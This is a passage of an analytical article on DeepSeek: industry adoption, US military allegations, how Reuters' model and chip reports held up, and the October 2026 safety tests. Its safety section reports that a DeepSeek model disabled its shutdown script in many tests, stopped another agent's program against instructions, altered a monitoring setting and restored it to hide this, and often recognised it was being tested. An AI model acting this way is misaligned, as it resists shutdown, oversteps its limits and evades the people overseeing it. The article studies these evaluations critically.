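Alibaba responded to DeepSeek by releasing a competing model, Qwen 2.5-Max, on 29 January 2025, the first day of the Lunar New Year holiday. Alibaba said that it beat V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model, but the comparison did not include R1.

Tencent, a company Ye had covered for years, adopted DeepSeek's models while continuing to develop its own. It began testing R1 in search on WeChat, which has more than a billion users. On the day of Xi's symposium, it also announced that selected users of its Yuanbao chatbot could choose between DeepSeek and Tencent's own new reasoning model, Fortune reported. Baidu said it would add DeepSeek to its search engine, and the carmaker BYD said it would put DeepSeek's software in its cars. Geely, Great Wall and Leapmotor had already announced similar plans.

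Companies could do this quickly because the models are open-weight. Tencent, for example, could run R1 on its own servers without paying DeepSeek for each question. This spread DeepSeek's name much faster than it raised the company's revenue. The Information reported that revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was roughly ten times that of all of 2025. That implies revenue of only about $7 million in 2025, when much of Chinese industry seemed to be adopting DeepSeek's models.

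### The claim that DeepSeek helps China's military

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said the support went beyond letting the armed forces download an open model. The Taipei Times version of Martina and Nellis's story reports several accusations, some much better supported than others.

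The official's most specific claim is that procurement records of the People's Liberation Army and related organisations mention DeepSeek more than 150 times. The official also said the company had provided technology services to military research institutes. Reuters could not verify the records. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show what DeepSeek did. A military institute could ask a contractor for a system that runs R1, and DeepSeek's name would appear in the tender without the company knowing. A contract signed by DeepSeek would be much stronger evidence.

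The official also accused DeepSeek of sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. Reuters noted that Chinese law would allow the government to demand such data, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't show that the sharing happened. US lawmakers had already pointed to technical links between DeepSeek and China Mobile, a state-owned operator that has since invested in DeepSeek.

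The official would not say whether DeepSeek's alleged attempt to buy chips through shell companies had worked, and gave no details of the companies. The official added that DeepSeek was also trying to remotely use chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which would not require shipping them to China.

DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips or its handling of user data, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not reply. Nvidia said it does not support companies that have broken the export rules. As in its other statements, it defended its own conduct more than DeepSeek's.

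Little has become public since then to settle the military claim. John Moolenaar's letter of January 2026 showed that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help, but not that DeepSeek had worked for the army. In June 2026 Reuters reported that a committee of US agencies had agreed in 2025 to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts what American companies can sell to those on it. Two people cited in the report said the Trump administration had held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

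This time Beijing did respond, with foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, as quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). He did not address whether DeepSeek had helped the military. The committee's decision suggests that the allegation against DeepSeek was more than one official's opinion, but outsiders still can't check the evidence behind it.

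## Did Reuters' reports about DeepSeek's next models prove right?

Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek planned to release a model called R2 in early May, but no known DeepSeek release has carried that name. The plan was probably real but fell through. Reuters' 2026 stories on the V4 model and on the safety of V4.1 have held up better, although readers of the V4 story could easily overestimate how much of the training had moved to Chinese chips.

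### R2

The claim about R2 comes from the February 2025 Reuters story based on interviews with a dozen former employees. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn also ran the story. Three people familiar with DeepSeek said the company was speeding up the release of R1's successor. Two of them said it had planned an early May release for R2 and now wanted to release it as early as possible, but they gave no new date. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

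DeepSeek released a series of updates instead. It updated V3 on 24 March 2025 (V3-0324) and R1 on 28 May (R1-0528), then released V3.1 in August. DeepSeek's transparency page dates V3.2 to 1 December, according to Nankezhou's *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*. DeepSeek released a preview of V4, the next full generation, on 24 April 2026, almost a year after R2 was due.

R1-0528 was probably not R2 under a more modest name, although it came out close enough to early May for that to be possible. Journalists were still describing R2 as unfinished in June and August.

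The Information and the Financial Times gave different reasons for R2's delay. In June 2025 The Information reported that Liang was not satisfied with the model's performance. It also reported that Chinese cloud companies might not have enough Nvidia chips to serve R2's users, because Washington had just restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China after the H800 ban. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but had gone back to Nvidia's after repeated technical problems.

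Both accounts rely on unnamed people. They are compatible, because failed training runs would delay DeepSeek by months and could leave Liang with a model he didn't like. The Financial Times gave the more specific explanation. The shortage of chips for cloud companies explains the delay less well, since it would limit how many people could use R2 but wouldn't stop DeepSeek from finishing it.

Reuters was probably right about DeepSeek's plan in February, and the plan then changed. Later reports support this because they described R2 as a real project that was running late, although their May date could have come from Reuters. The claim that DeepSeek would release R2 even sooner looks less accurate. Managers may have wanted this, but the claim was a poor guide to what the engineers could do.

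DeepSeek may also have had little reason to keep a separate R series once a single model could handle both complex reasoning and quick answers. V3.1 had a mode for each, as the security company SPLX explained in *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025).

### V4 and Huawei's chips

On 24 April 2026, Baptista, Wang and Pan reported in *China's AI darling DeepSeek previews new model* that V4 was "adapted for Huawei chip technology". The full credits list four other contributors, but not Ye. One of the four is Liam Mo, who had covered the 2024 price war with Baptista.

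V4 comes in two sizes, and both are mixtures of experts like V3. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to *Primers • DeepSeek V4*, an online guide to the model. V4-Pro is about 2.4 times as large as V3 but needs only about a third more computation for each token, at least in the parts that depend on parameters. The smaller V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters. V4 can handle more than a million tokens at once, roughly the length of several long novels.

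DeepSeek said that V4-Pro beat every other open model on tests of world knowledge and trailed only Google's Gemini-Pro-3.1. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer who had tried the model, told Reuters he would be cautious about the benchmark results until there were independent evaluations. One such evaluation, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put V4-Pro about eight months behind the best models. DeepSeek's claim could still be true, because it covers only world knowledge, but V4-Pro was not second overall in CAISI's evaluation, which combined the results of several kinds of test.

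During the day, Reuters revised what its story said about the chips used to train V4. In an early version, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026), Reuters noted that DeepSeek had not disclosed which chips it used. In the updated version, Baptista and colleagues replaced that remark with a statement from Huawei that its chips had done some of the training. The statement is useful, but it comes from the company selling the chips, and "some" could mean a brief trial or most of the work. Readers of the later version would not learn that DeepSeek had not disclosed this information.

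The distinction matters because running a model is much easier than training it. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, by the same calculation as for V3.

Coordinating the chips is the bigger difficulty. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks and constantly exchange results, so one faulty chip or slow connection can hold up the rest. When a company runs the finished model for customers, each group of servers has its own copy, so a fault affects only the people using that group. Engineers can therefore get a model to run on Huawei's chips well before they can train one on them, which is roughly what the Financial Times had described with R2.

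Most of the evidence in the V4 story is about running the model. Huawei said its whole line of Ascend "supernodes", large groups of linked chips, supported V4. He Hui, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, said the launch showed that top Chinese models "can now run on Chinese hardware". DeepSeek had not abandoned Nvidia, which lists its H100, H200, H20 and B200 chips as suitable for a later version of V4-Flash.

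Reuters was right that DeepSeek and Huawei were working closely together, but it exaggerated in calling this a "pivot to Huawei". Investors seem to have read it much the same way, since shares in the Chinese chipmakers Hua Hong and SMIC rose 15% and 10% that day.

### A chip of its own, and V4.1

In July 2026 CNA published *China's DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say*, in which unnamed sources said DeepSeek was developing its own AI chip. If it succeeded, DeepSeek would become Huawei's competitor as well as its partner. The project would fit Liang's complaints about the shortage of computing power. No chip had appeared by early December, but that is weak evidence against the report, because designing an advanced chip and getting it manufactured usually takes years.

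The claim about V4's low running cost is easier to check, and it has held up. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told Reuters at the launch that V4 handled very long texts much more cheaply than competing top models. DeepSeek later replaced the preview of V4-Flash with an official version, V4-Flash-0731. In August, DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* that this version had overtaken the larger V4-Pro on independent tests and cost a fraction as much as comparable proprietary models. DeepSeek had achieved this through further training, without changing the model's design.

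Tunstall had also pointed out that V4 could not process images or video. DeepSeek addressed this in V4.1 Flash, which it began testing in September with a new design that the company said was faster, cheaper and able to handle more than text. Liu (2026) reported in *Early Testers Hail 'Incredibly Fast' DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Beta Tests* that each account could make only 20 requests at a time. On 17 October, DeepSeek replaced V4.1 Flash on its website, app and API with an update called V4.1-Flash-1017, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash发布新版本* on TMTPost's Chinese site, 钛媒体. Ten days later, Reuters reported on the update's safety.

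### The October 2026 safety tests

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members are from Tsinghua University, ran the tests. Its 34 evaluations examined how V4.1-Flash-1017 behaves as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Fangcun used the same public interface as any paying customer and said DeepSeek had given it no money, free computing or special access. Geo News' copy of the Reuters story, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), credits only the agency.

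The best-known result is about shutdown. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) describes how the model worked through maths questions on a simulated Linux computer, where it could edit the script that would end its session. When it received only a warning that shutdown was coming, it disabled the script in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%, or 2.56% in Blanco's more precise figure.

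If Fangcun ran both versions equally often, it would have needed at least 117 runs of each to get the two percentages. With 117 runs each, the model would have disabled the script 46 times in one version and three times in the other. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. It suggests that the model kept working because nobody had told it that stopping mattered more, and that it mostly obeyed once somebody did. This is still a serious weakness in an agent, because its users will not think of every instruction it needs.

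In a result that is harder to excuse, the model stopped another AI agent's program during a long task to free up memory, although it had been instructed not to interfere. Blanco adds that it changed a setting to get around monitoring and later changed it back, so someone who inspected only the computer's final state would have found nothing wrong. These incidents show that the model can do such things, but neither account gives a rate.

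Reuters also reported that the model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones involving blackmail. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives more of Fangcun's numbers in *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026):

- In 109 simulated mental health crises, 99.1% of conversations included protective behaviour. The share flagged as harmful fell from about 70% with early V4 to 20.2%.
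- In tests of whether the model would manipulate users into staying, the flagged share fell from 73.64% to 4.55%.
- In 80 workplace tasks that set performance targets against the rules, the model never broke the rules on its own initiative.

These are large improvements, but the first result is less reassuring than it looks because, if both percentages cover the same 109 conversations, at least 21 of them contained both protective and harmful behaviour. Finding no violations in 80 tasks is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 4%.

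Reuters left out how other companies' models had done. Fangcun compared seven models, and Blanco reports that DeepSeek's results were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without that comparison, a reader could easily mistake a problem shared by many AI agents for one specific to DeepSeek.

Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek did not release this version until 17 October. Fangcun must have run its earlier tests on other models or on the previous V4.1 Flash, so it had at most nine days with the new version.

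DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

#### Did the model know it was being tested?

Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. 新智元 reports that the model showed signs of recognising the test in 77% to 95% of cases when the safety conflict was obvious. The range fell to 25% to 67% when Fangcun presented the tasks as ordinary engineering or research.

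Other researchers have found the same thing. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that V4-Pro had noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests that extends to controlling robots, found that V4.1 Flash suspected a test in 39% of hazardous episodes (255 of 660, matching the shutdown figure only by coincidence) and in 31% of the harmless episodes used for comparison.

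This could bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make Fangcun's results too favorable. Or it may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle and disable it, when it would have left a real one alone. InternetUA's *Недоліки відкритості* (2026) also describes Fangcun's worry that future models could mistake real work for a test. Fangcun had so far found no direct evidence of harm from this.

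#### A second test, and DeepSeek's new policy

A month later, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gave similar results for the August version of the larger model. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases, or 12% with guardrails (extra protections around the model). DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation, but Concordia said DeepSeek had agreed the fee in advance and could not change or veto the findings. The unflattering results make that easier to believe. Concordia also saw frequent signs that the model recognised the shutdown test, so its results have the same weakness as Fangcun's.

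The guardrails matter because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. DeepSeek can put them around the version it hosts, but it can't make people who download the model use them. Users can also remove the restrictions that DeepSeek trained into the model. On 24 October, a week after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017, an American startup called Abliteration AI published a version with weakened restrictions, InternetUA reported.

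DeepSeek responded to this general problem on 3 December with a policy for releasing future models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes it as a framework that can restrict the release of weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model will need one approval for DeepSeek's own service and another before anyone can download it. DeepSeek will also compare each model with the strongest open model available. This is sensible because releasing a model adds less danger if people can already download a more capable one. The policy came about a week after Concordia's report, but DeepSeek had probably been working on it for longer.

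It also qualifies Reuters' July report that Liang would "probably" keep the most advanced models open. He still can, but each model now has to pass a safety review first.

### How the predictions turned out

| Date of report | Claim | Kind of source | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | DeepSeek had planned R2 for early May | Two unnamed people | No known model called R2 |
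| February 2025 | DeepSeek was bringing R2 forward | Three unnamed people | Wrong about the result, perhaps right about the intention |
| April 2026 | A final version of V4 would follow the preview, with no date given | DeepSeek | Official V4-Flash released as version 0731 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek wanted funding at a valuation above $20 billion | The Information, cited by Reuters | Round closed in June at more than twice that valuation |
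| July 2026 | DeepSeek was developing its own chip | Unnamed sources | No known chip yet |
| July 2026 | The most advanced models would probably stay open | Transcript obtained by Yicai, cited by Reuters | Still the stated approach, now with safety conditions |
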